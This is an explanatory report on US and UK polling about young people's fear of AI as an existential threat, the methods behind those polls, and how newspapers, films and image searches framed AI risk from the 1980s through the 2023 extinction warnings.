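# How Young People See AI as an Existential Threat, and How the News and Search Engines Present It

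## What counts as an existential threat, and how age groups are compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people once thought only a human mind could do, such as holding a conversation or writing a computer program. Most people first got to talk to it after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Pollsters had already begun asking Americans how they felt about AI, and some now ask whether it could end the human race. Adults under 30 were the least worried age group in 2021, but by 2026 they were about as worried as older adults. It is harder to establish exactly what they fear. Some AI researchers and company heads have warned of human extinction, while a 22-year-old may be worried about finding a first job, and newspapers can report both fears in the same words.

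### Two senses of "existential threat"

In writing on AI risk, an existential threat (or existential risk) is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control of its future. People might survive but lose that control if AI systems made the important decisions and nobody could regain control of them. In everyday English, the phrase also covers a danger to someone's livelihood or way of life, as an image generator can be to an illustrator.

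Pollsters ask about both human extinction and the loss of human purpose. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 64% of respondents agreed that AI, "by replacing human beings in most tasks", "will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life".

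Either number could appear under the headline "Americans see AI as an existential threat". The headline would use the phrase as AI researchers do if it described the answers to YouGov's question, but only in the everyday sense if it described agreement with the statement about purpose. In the second case, a reader who had just seen a story about extinction would conclude that nearly two-thirds of the country fears the end of humanity. The 64% is also less reliable than it looks. Respondents chose between that statement and an opposite one, that AI will free people to find greater purpose, and the two shares add up to 100%, so "neither" was apparently not an option. Rainie and Anderson also describe their sample as US adults in one place and as adult users of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) in another, and those users may well feel differently from people who avoid the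 models.

Journalists do switch between meanings. Business Insider reported a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll as showing that 61% of American adults believe AI poses "an existential threat to humanity", then broke down by vote how many believe it poses "risks to civilization". A long collapse of trade and government would be a disaster for civilization but would leave most people alive.

When a survey lists both fears, more people worry about losing jobs to AI than about AI destroying civilization. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had YouGov survey nearly 52,000 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reported that 64% worried about job loss and 27% about a rogue AI destroying civilization, the least common fear on the list. People also differ on how AI might threaten human survival. In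 Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but when they had to pick, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

### General concern, belief in extinction, and salience

General concern is the broadest thing pollsters measure. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the latest results. Someone annoyed by customer-service bots and someone who expects extinction can both answer "more concerned", so a rise in that answer is not evidence that more people expect extinction.

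General worry about AI isn't purely evidence of job fears either. Reuters/Ipsos asked the same people about both in June 2026. According to CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 73% were worried about the increased use of AI, and 53% worried that it could put them or someone in their household out of work. So at least a fifth were worried about AI but not about job losses in their household.

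The wording of a question about whether AI could end the human race determines whether people answer with a feeling or an estimate. Asked "How concerned are you?", someone who puts the chance at 1% may answer "very" because they find even that appalling. A poll for Politico in September 2026 asked for something closer to an estimate. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Blaze Media summarized this as more than half believing that AI "could wipe out humanity". That is a fair use of "could", but the total is 37% without the moderate group.

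Small changes in wording can also make polls from different years hard to compare. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race. This doesn't show that fear of AI has fallen from the 46% of 2023, because the 2026 question doesn't mention AI. A respondent thinking of nuclear weapons could answer yes to it.

Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. A voter can believe that AI might well end humanity and still choose a candidate based on rent. To measure salience, a pollster has to make people choose between issues, for instance by asking for the most important problem facing the country. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war led with 55%, and climate change drew 34%. This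 question made respondents choose between dangers, but only by how likely each is to cause extinction, so someone who rarely thinks about AI could still pick it.

### Framing and agenda-setting

Framing means choosing which aspects of a subject a text stresses, and so which causes and remedies it suggests. The Politico poll is a handy example because two outlets wrote it up within a day of each other. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, for the technology site Futurism, presented the result as the public buying what AI leaders tell it about their own products. The implied cause is corporate messaging, and the natural remedy is to trust the companies less. Blaze Media stressed that Trump and Harris voters share the fear and then turned to whether development should pause, which makes the matter one for government. Both outlets were working from the same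 survey. ("Terrified" is Futurism's addition, incidentally. The answer options described levels of risk, and a person can judge a risk moderate quite calmly.)

Agenda-setting is the effect of the amount of news coverage on which issues people think matter. Public First ran the Politico poll from September 13 to 15, 2026, while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the headlines. If more Americans had named AI as a top national problem that week than a month earlier, but the share expecting extinction had stayed the same, that would be agenda-setting without a change in belief. One survey can't show this, because the same questions would also need to have been asked before the headlines.

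### Age, period and cohort

Suppose a poll finds 25-year-olds more worried about AI than 65-year-olds. One explanation is an age effect, a difference due to people's current stage of life. Ipsos gives the examples that people date more when they are young and buy larger cars once they start a family. Fear of losing one's job could produce an age effect in worry about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a pair of surveys from the University of Pennsylvania, 73% of respondents aged 65 and over answered the question about losing work to AI by saying they were not working.

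A cohort effect comes instead from the years in which a person grew up, and it lasts. Pew Research Center's *Age and generations* gives the example of Americans who turned 18 under Richard Nixon, who tended to vote more Democratic than people slightly older or younger. A period effect comes from events that affect everyone at once. Pew Research Center (2023) uses the example of Watergate, the scandal that ended Nixon's presidency and lowered trust in government in all age groups. The release of ChatGPT may have had a period effect on concern about AI.

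One poll cannot separate these effects, and the reason is arithmetic. Write $a$ for a person's age, $p$ for the year of the poll and $c$ for the year of birth. Then $a = p - c$, give or take a birthday, so any two of them fix the third. Suppose that concern depends on all three in the simplest possible way:

$$y = \alpha a + \beta p + \gamma c$$

In a single poll $p$ is the same for everybody, and substituting $c = p - a$ gives

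$$y = (\alpha - \gamma)\,a + \text{constant}$$

The poll therefore measures only the difference $\alpha - \gamma$. Suppose 25-year-olds are 20 points more worried than 65-year-olds, or half a point for each year of age. Worry might fall by half a point with every year a person lives ($\alpha = -0.5$, $\gamma = 0$), or it might stay constant over a person's life and be half a point higher for each later year of birth ($\alpha = 0$, $\gamma = 0.5$). Both would produce the same poll results, but in the first case today's 25-year-olds will worry less as they age, while in the second the whole country will worry more as older cohorts die.

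More polls alone cannot determine $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Since $a - p + c$ is always zero, the values $\alpha + k$, $\beta - k$ and $\gamma + k$ fit every poll in the series exactly as well for any number $k$. Statisticians call this the identification problem, and they can get around it only by adding assumptions. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* shows one way to do this, using nearly 60 years of US census survey data. Its model treats age as a smooth curve, and each generation and each survey year as a group with its own shift up or down. The model still showed a clear generational difference in marriage, but not in how often young adults move house, where a plain comparison had suggested one.

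The same article recommends using at least 50 years of data, ideally, but Pew's question on concern about AI goes back only to 2021. No one can run this kind of analysis on fear of AI, so claims that such fear is a permanent trait of a generation are guesses for now. The Survey Center on American Life's *Generation Z and the Transformation of American Adolescence* quotes the Pew researcher Kim Parker, who says the useful question is how young adults today differ from young adults at some point in the past. This more modest comparison holds age constant but still mixes period and cohort effects.

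### Why "18 to 29" is not Gen Z

Gen Z is a birth cohort, while "adults aged 18 to 29" is an age bracket. Pew Research Center's *Defining generations* (2019) starts Gen Z with people born in 1997, and a common end point is 2012, but Pew warns that these conventional boundaries are not scientifically defined. In 2026 the two groups nearly coincide among adults, because the oldest members of Gen Z are turning 29. Gen Z also includes teenagers aged 14 to 17, whom polls of adults leave out. The overlap among adults was smaller in 2021, when almost all people aged 25 to 29 were Millennials, born from 1981 to 1996.

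The difference matters most for trends. The age bracket covers the same ages every year, but the people in it change. Between 2021 and 2026, about five of its twelve birth years aged out and were replaced by younger ones. A series on Gen Z instead follows the same birth years as they get older. Morning Consult (2026) found that the share of its Gen Z respondents who were students fell from 25% to 16% in about four years, while the share who were married rose from 9% to 15%. If job worries rose in "Gen Z" over those years, part of the rise may only reflect that more of them had jobs to lose.

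Some of the change in the age bracket could also come from new members replacing old ones, but there is a limit to how much. On Pew's question, concern among adults under 30 rose by 24 points from 2021 to 2026. Newcomers made up about five-twelfths of the bracket by 2026, so if nobody who stayed had changed their mind, the newcomers would have to be nearly 58 points more concerned than the people they replaced (24 ÷ 5/12). This is hard to believe, so many of the people who stayed must have become more worried too.

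Reporters use generational labels loosely. Allwork.Space's *Gen Z Sees AI As A Bigger Job Threat Than Immigration* (2025) covers the Harvard Youth Poll of November 2025, which surveyed people aged 18 to 29, though the 29-year-olds were Millennials by Pew's definition. The finding concerns job prospects. Government Technology's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects* reports that 59% saw AI as a threat to those prospects, and more than half of these called the threat minor. The Gallup survey in California Insider's *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds* covers ages 14 to 29, while Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) covers 18 to 34. Differences between these polls' results may be due only to their different age ranges.

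### What gap between age groups can be trusted

Even with identical questions and brackets, a poll reaches only some of the people in each group. For a percentage $p$ (written as a fraction, and no longer the year of the poll) from a group of $n$ respondents, the 95% margin of error is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{D\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the estimate that covers 95% of a normal distribution. $D$ is the design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance. Pollsters give extra weight to people who are underrepresented in the sample, which makes the estimate less precise.

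The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, of whom 213 were aged 18 to 29, and reported a design effect of 1.67. For a result near 50%, then,

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1.67 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{213}} \approx 0.087$$

or plus or minus 8.7 points. The 213 young respondents carry about as much information as a simple random sample of 128. Putting the full 1,320 into the formula gives 3.49 points against the center's published 3.48, so the method is right. One caveat is that 1.67 describes the whole sample, and the design effect among the young alone could be somewhat higher or lower.

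The difference between two groups is subject to the error in both, so its margin is $\sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the groups' own margins. The survey had 289 respondents aged 65 and over, for a margin of 7.5 points, and the margin on the gap between old and young is about 11.4 points. Near 50%, a difference between these groups smaller than about 11 points could easily be due to chance. Judging the gap by the headline margin of 3.5 points would be far too lenient. Requiring that the two groups' ranges not overlap would be too strict, since that takes a gap of 16 points.

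Among under-30s, 47% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, against 30% of those 65 and over, a statistically significant difference. The 42% among people aged 30 to 49 is not significantly different from the 47%. Searching a long survey for age gaps is also likely to turn up some false ones, because on average one comparison in twenty will pass this test by chance when there is no real difference. For changes over time in the Annenberg surveys, the formula for separate samples overstates the error, because most respondents answered both waves and a person's two answers tend to agree.

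All of this assumes a random sample. A probability panel like Annenberg's roughly meets that assumption, because the pollster recruits its members by random selection. YouGov's respondents come from an opt-in panel, which people sign up for themselves, so its margin of error holds only if weighting has corrected for how volunteers differ from everyone else.

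## To 2022: AI in newspapers and image searches before ChatGPT

Newspapers had been writing about AI for decades when Pew first asked Americans how they felt about it, in 2021. Five research teams studied parts of that coverage using content analysis, which means counting topics, tones or claims in a defined set of texts by fixed rules. Their data run from 1985 to 2021. The teams that looked for stories about AI as a danger to humanity found that such stories were a small part of the coverage. The teams disagree about whether the coverage as a whole was hopeful or fearful, mostly because they counted different things.

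### How much room loss of control had

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied only the New York Times. They collected everything it published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than 3 million articles, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. One of the fears was loss of control of powerful AI systems. Fast and Horvitz gave the example of Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

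In thirty years of articles, the workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control, about eight a year in a newspaper that published roughly 100,000 articles a year. The true figure may be lower, because Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if only one worker out of three had chosen it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labelled paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two votes would have removed these errors but missed about 40% of the real cases, which is too many to lose when there are so few.

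The fear was becoming more common, though. By the 2010s the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than triple what it had been in the 1980s. In 2009 the paper reported that computer scientists, alarmed by advances in AI, were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. By 2015 it was explaining why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried. The total number of AI articles also rose steeply after 2009, so the number mentioning loss of control grew even faster than their share. Someone who was 25 when Pew first asked its question turned 18 around 2014, in the middle of this rise.

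Fast and Horvitz also checked whether the trend went beyond one newspaper. They trained software on the labelled paragraphs to recognize loss of control and ran it on posts mentioning AI on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015. The share of posts about loss of control showed a similar trend. This doesn't show whether the posters got the idea from the press, since both may have been reacting to the same remarks by famous people.

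Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) studied a wider range of outlets in *Contending Frames*, an analysis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then used lists of phrases to detect four frames. "Competition" presents AI as a race between countries or companies, "Economic Gold Rush" as a potential source of wealth, and "World Without Work" as a future replacement for workers. The fourth, "Killer Robots", comes closest to an existential threat. Its phrase list included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", but also "autonomous weapons" and "laws of war".

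Only 480 articles matched the Killer Robots list, or about 0.4% of those that mentioned AI. The frame peaked in 2015 as a share of AI articles, and by 2020 it was the least common of the four, at 0.2%. Many of the 480 must have been about weapons treaties, so even fewer were about extinction. However, the search would have missed an article warning that AI might "wipe out humanity" unless it also contained one of the listed phrases.

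The 0.4% also understates what a newspaper reader saw, because three press-release services supplied 43% of the AI articles in the database, and companies rarely issue press releases about the dangers of their own products. The New York Times published 121 of the 480 Killer Robots articles, and this frame was more common there than any of the other three. Imbrie and colleagues also read a sample of 250 articles as a check and found six that their searches should have caught. At that rate, the searches would have missed about 3,000 articles across all four frames, nearly as many as the 3,207 they found.

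Counting is harder when a category mixes the two senses of "existential threat". *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2022) examined coverage of AI and automation in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1985 to 2020. The researchers first ran a topic model, software that groups words that tend to occur together, on 10,089 articles. It produced ten topics, and work was the most prominent over time. They then read 1,039 of the articles and sorted passages into ten frames, from the most utopian, "Gate to heaven", to the most dystopian, "Frankenstein monster".

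Cools and colleagues define the "Frankenstein monster" frame as AI that is a crucial threat to humankind or to what it means to be human. Their example is an algorithm that takes over jobs, and they found the frame especially in articles about work. A milder frame, "Kasparov syndrome", covers AI that might one day overrule humans but hasn't yet. It is named after the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and its example is also job loss. A count of either frame would therefore be a poor measure of how often the two newspapers discussed the end of humanity.

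Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, listed a threat to human existence as a separate risk. They searched for "artificial intelligence" in USA Today, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and the Washington Post from January 2009 to September 2018, and randomly sampled 399 articles in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's output. Three graduate students coded the sample. Threat was the main topic of 34 articles (8.5%) and reached its highest level in 2018.

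The students also used a three-point scale to score how specifically each article discussed a risk. Articles tended to describe misuse, job loss and privacy more concretely than any benefit of AI, but were relatively vague about a threat to human existence. A reader in 2018 could therefore learn much more about how AI might take someone's job than about how it might endanger everyone.

In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) analysed 3,098 items from the New York Times, the Guardian and the technology outlets Wired and Gizmodo, published from January 2010 to May 2021. Software sorted the items by vocabulary into 14 clusters, which the two researchers labelled as frames. They then searched for four risks, but not for extinction: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and misinformation. More than half of the items mentioned at least one of the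 four, most often bias (931 items). Some stories about extinction may be in the largest cluster, "Robots in Culture" (691 items), whose typical words include "robot", "science", "fiction" and "novel", but nobody has separated them out.

### Why the studies disagree about tone

Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones over their thirty years. Cools and colleagues also judged the coverage more optimistic than pessimistic overall, although two of their three most common frames, "Shortcoming" and "Conflict", were on the dystopian side. (The third was "Helping hand", in which AI is a useful tool.)

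Chuan and colleagues found a more even balance between benefits and risks. Of their 399 articles, 52.9% mentioned at least one benefit and 47.6% at least one risk. Their breakdown by topic gives a narrower gap, with 195 articles for benefits and 188 for risks, and they don't explain why the two sets of figures differ. They also found that negative articles became more common as coverage grew, especially in 2018. Since Fast and Horvitz's data stop in 2016, both teams could be right about the years they studied.

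The findings of Nguyen and Hekman and those of Imbrie and colleagues at CSET are harder to reconcile, because they cover nearly the same period. Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage became more critical over time. Imbrie and colleagues found that the Killer Robots and World Without Work frames both declined as a share of AI articles after 2015, while the Gold Rush frame kept growing until 2018. The most likely explanation is that journalists changed what they criticized. A story about a hiring program that discriminates against women is critical by Nguyen and Hekman's measure, but it probably matches none of the CSET phrases. If this explanation is right, worry about bias and surveillance grew while stories about killer robots and mass unemployment became a smaller share of AI coverage.

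Nguyen and Hekman also scored the tone of each item with software that measures how close its words are to a list of positive and negative words. Gizmodo averaged 0.32, Wired 0.08, the Guardian −0.02 and the New York Times −0.15. The averages are close to zero and the standard deviations close to one, as they would be if the scores had been standardized. The New York Times's score therefore probably means that its coverage was slightly more negative than the typical item in this sample, and it doesn't prove that the newspaper was hostile to AI. The largest gap between two outlets is less than half a standard deviation.

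The studies that agree on an optimistic tone aren't really independent, because they all rely heavily on the New York Times. It was Fast and Horvitz's whole sample and one of the two newspapers Cools and colleagues studied. It also supplied 1,475 of the articles that Chuan and colleagues drew from, which is two-thirds of the total if one adds up their figures for each newspaper (these come to 2,211, though they give a total of 2,485). The three studies mainly show that one newspaper was more hopeful than fearful about AI for most of the period. Tabloids and local television are almost absent from all this work.

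The studies differ even on how much coverage there was, which matters for agenda-setting. In Nguyen and Hekman's sample, the number of AI articles peaked in 2018 and then fell. In the CSET data, the 728 articles with the Competition frame made up 1.3% of AI articles in 2020, which implies a total of about 56,000 that year, nearly half of the nine-year total. Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for changes in which sources the database included, which could account for much of the 2020 jump. None of the five teams measured who read the articles, so we can't tell from their counts how much of this coverage reached people who were under 30 in 2021.

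### What six search engines showed in February 2020

People also saw AI in pictures. In *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021) audited image search only. In a search audit, researchers run fixed queries on search engines under controlled conditions and classify the results. The study was done before search engines put AI-written summaries above their links.

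On February 27, 2020, researchers set up 200 simulated users, programs that operate a web browser as a person would, on 100 virtual machines in Frankfurt. Half used Chrome and half used Firefox, and all started with their browsing history cleared. Each program opened the image search of one engine, typed "artificial intelligence" and scrolled until at least 50 pictures had loaded. The engines were Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, the Chinese engine Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex. Technical problems, such as the engines' defenses against bots, stopped some of the programs, and 178 finished.

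Search engines shuffle their results, partly to test which order works best, so a single user sees only one version. To capture more versions, Makhortykh and colleagues had about thirty programs type the same two words. They split the first 30 results that each program received into blocks of ten, then merged the matching blocks from all programs on the same engine, dropping duplicates. If every program had received the same pictures, the merged first block would have held ten, but it held 11 on Google and 16 on Bing.

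Two people then coded every picture on three questions:

1. Does it contain anything human-like, such as a figure or a body part?
2. If so, is the figure white, non-white, a mixture of both, abstract (of no human race) or impossible to determine?
3. Is it male, female, a mixture, sexless or impossible to determine?

The coders followed earlier work in treating color as a racial attribute, so they counted an android made of white plastic as white. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.73 for human likeness, 0.69 for race and 0.67 for sex. Makhortykh and colleagues call these values acceptable, and the coders settled their disagreements by discussion. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

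Nearly all of the pictures showed AI as human-like. On Google and Yandex, every picture in the top ten results did. Bing and DuckDuckGo started lower but reached 100% in later blocks. On most engines, fewer than 10% of pictures showed AI in any other way, which is at most one picture in a block of 10 to 16. Only Baidu had a larger share of pictures without human features. Because a single picture could move an engine's share by six to ten percentage points, the ranking of the other five engines is unreliable.

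Most of the human-like pictures on the Western engines had no identifiable race, such as a schematic brain or a bluish figure. The rest were almost all white. Only Baidu and Yandex returned non-white people, and these were mostly developers or users of AI. Only two pictures showed the AI itself with black or brown skin. Yet both engines put more white figures at the top of their results than most Western engines did.

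The results for gender were less lopsided. Most of the figures had no apparent gender. On the Western engines, female figures appeared lower in the results but rarely made up more than 10% of them, and male figures were almost absent. Baidu and Yandex favored male figures. Makhortykh and colleagues found no sexualized robots, although these are common in films, and suggest that search companies had already worked to reduce gender bias. They attribute the whiteness of the figures to the engines choosing images largely by the surrounding text and the website's rank, so that a stock picture on a government or university page would rank high whatever it showed. The audit did not test this explanation.

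The audit's most important limitation for a report about fear is that the coders did not record whether a picture was threatening. A glowing brain and a metal skull with red eyes would both count as human-like, though the brain would probably reassure most people. The team also used only one query, on one day, from one city. A search for "can AI kill us" might have returned quite different pictures, and nobody tested how either set affected people's opinions. The audit does show that by early 2020 a neutral search usually returned pictures of AI with a body or a brain, although most AI systems in use were programs with neither. Such pictures may make stories about robots turning on people easier to imagine, but nobody has measured this effect.

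### Film and fiction

Films and television came close to news as a source of ideas about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Most of the researchers worked at Google. Of the respondents, 45% said they had learned about AI from social media, 42% from television reports, 40% from movies or TV shows and 32% from magazine or online articles. Only 13% named their own experience with products that use AI. Some mentioned fiction without prompting, including an Australian who thought AI could be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)". In a 2016 CBS News survey that Kelley and colleagues cite, only 19% had seen none of several movies about AI.

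*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, asked more directly about the stories, surveying 1,078 people in the UK through an online panel weighted to match the population. Cave and Dihal had earlier sorted English-language stories about AI into four hopes and four matching fears, and the survey described each in a short statement. Respondents said whether they had heard the idea in the media or in conversation, and rated on ten-point scales how they felt about it and how likely it was to come true. The table counts the three lowest or highest points of each scale.

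| Story | What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely to come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease | Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | Strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
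| Alienation | Make us prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The Uprising story was well known, and nearly a third of respondents thought it likely. But the statement was only that computers might become more powerful than us, and someone could agree with it without expecting anybody to die. According to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), an earlier British Science Association survey asked about survival itself and found that 36% of the British public believed AI threatened humanity's long-term survival.

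There is little direct evidence that such beliefs came from fiction. Before showing the eight statements, Cave and colleagues asked respondents to describe AI as they would to a friend, and 622 did. A quarter mentioned robots, and 7.7% volunteered some kind of anxiety, often in a single word such as "scary". Only 14 mentioned fiction, including six who named Spielberg's film *AI: Artificial Intelligence* and two who named *The Terminator*. These low numbers are only weak evidence against the influence of films, because the question didn't ask where people's ideas came from. Someone who pictures a robot may have got the image from a film, or from a newspaper that used a still from one. Cave and colleagues note that British tabloids often ran pictures of the Terminator next to fairly harmless AI stories, as they and others had reported in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI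 and why they matter*.

Respondents with less education and income, who are more typical tabloid readers, were less likely to have heard the Uprising story than better-off and better-educated respondents, at 39% against 47%. One would expect the opposite if people mainly learned the story from tabloids. Men were also more likely to know it than women, at 48% against 39%. Cave and colleagues suggest that more men know it because publishers and studios long aimed science fiction at teenage boys. That would fit an influence from fiction, but they did not ask respondents what they read or watched.

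Cave and colleagues asked respondents whether each story would affect them personally within their lifetime. Age made almost no difference for Uprising, with 20% of those aged 16 to 34, 23% of those aged 35 to 54 and 21% of those aged 55 and over saying yes. The youngest group was the least likely to expect Obsolescence, which includes losing one's job to a machine, at 33% compared with 40% of the middle group and 37% of the oldest.

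## 2023: Warnings of human extinction reach the front page

Stories about AI ending humanity were rare until OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Six months later they were on front pages, largely because well-known scientists and executives had signed two short public warnings. Coverage of AI overall rose tenfold in the six months after the release compared with the six months before, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). The study used 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. Software labelled the kinds of situation described in 49,120 sentences about AI, such as a person giving a warning. After the release, the articles associated AI more closely with danger, and experts and political leaders became more central to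 the coverage.

The tenfold figure may be too high, because Ryazanov and colleagues found their articles through Google Search, which may favor recent pages. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) used a media database instead. It counted 273 headlines about AI in ten European and American newspapers in the six months before the release and 1,409 in the six months after, about five times as many. Even if the share of AI stories about extinction had stayed the same, the number of extinction stories would have grown about fivefold.

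### From the pause letter to the cover of TIME

Newspapers had carried such warnings for years before 2023. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) surveys about 200 UK newspaper articles on the subject going back to 2007. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees appeared in them for years. When Rees and two others set up a center at Cambridge in 2012 to study existential risks, some tabloids called it the center for Terminator studies. Elon Musk was already calling AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. The difference in 2023 was that anyone could try a chatbot, and some of the people who had built the technology were giving the warnings too.

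In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training certain AI systems. More than a thousand people signed it, including Musk. The signatories questioned whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). This is a warning about losing control of the future, not necessarily about extinction. The Daily Mail put it more simply in its March 29 headline, "Could AI destroy humanity?"

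Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots, made the next big headlines at the start of May, when he left Google and warned of an existential risk. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of executives and academics signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

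The Independent's headline was "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn". That changes the meaning. The signatories wanted governments to give the two dangers comparable priority, which someone could support while thinking that nuclear war is far more likely. The statement also contained no explanation of how extinction would happen. The BBC listed some of the center's scenarios, and Nerlich reproduces four of them:

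- someone uses drug-discovery software to make chemical weapons
- AI-written misinformation undermines collective decisions
- a few people or regimes gain control of powerful AI and use it for surveillance and censorship
- humans become dependent on machines, as in the film *WALL-E*

None of these requires an AI that turns on its makers, and most would leave a great many people alive.

In June TIME put "The End of Humanity" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted. The same month, many newspapers reported a warning from an adviser to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, that AI could be powerful enough to kill many humans within two years. They also printed calmer views. Rees told the Independent that AI was a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not wipe out humanity.

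By autumn, politicians were also talking about extinction. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's words about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. In November, the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. These events gave political reporters a reason to write about extinction too.

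### Who the newspapers quoted

In her London School of Economics master's thesis, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) examined whose voices appeared in these stories. She searched a newspaper database for UK articles published between November 30, 2022 and May 30, 2023 that combined a term for AI with one such as "existential threat", "extinction", "rogue" or "doomsday". After she removed accidental matches from the 423 results, 196 articles from 33 newspapers remained. The weekly number peaked in May. The Daily Mail (32), the Independent (31) and the Guardian (30) published nearly half of the articles. Most of the 196 mentioned the danger only in passing.

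She then read five articles closely, using critical discourse analysis, a method of examining how the wording of a text reflects and supports the power of particular groups. The five were very different:

- The Daily Mail's long piece was full of words like "sinister" and "monstrous". It cited Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Bill Gates, and ended by suggesting that people should abandon AI development.
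- The Independent's short report on the May statement quoted Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.
- The Guardian's was an opinion piece by the novelist Stephen Marche, who called talk of extinction silly and a distraction.
- In the Times, two Oxford professors proposed six ways to contain AI and warned against regulating it too heavily.
- A columnist in the Herald, a Scottish newspaper, mentioned the threat briefly before turning to disinformation and the Scottish economy.

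Horváthová concluded that Musk, Altman and Hinton dominated the discussion. All the sources in the five articles were men from the global north, and one of the few women mentioned was the victim of a misused photograph. Few of the specialists came from outside computer science, the AI industry or government. Only Marche seriously questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings.

The articles also tended to quote somebody important on the danger, with little explanation of how a catastrophe might happen. A reader could learn that Hinton was frightened without learning why, and would have had to decide whether to believe him based mostly on his reputation.

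The claim about who dominated is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on a close reading of five articles. Horváthová chose them to cover the range of treatments, adding articles until she stopped finding new themes. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of story existed, but it gives little evidence of how common each kind was. She doesn't give a count of the people quoted in all 196 articles, so it is unclear whether The Independent's report is typical. An older count that she cites is consistent with the claim, though. In the first eight months of 2018, industry supplied 33% of the sources in UK coverage of AI, nearly twice as many as universities, and 12% of the articles referred to Musk.

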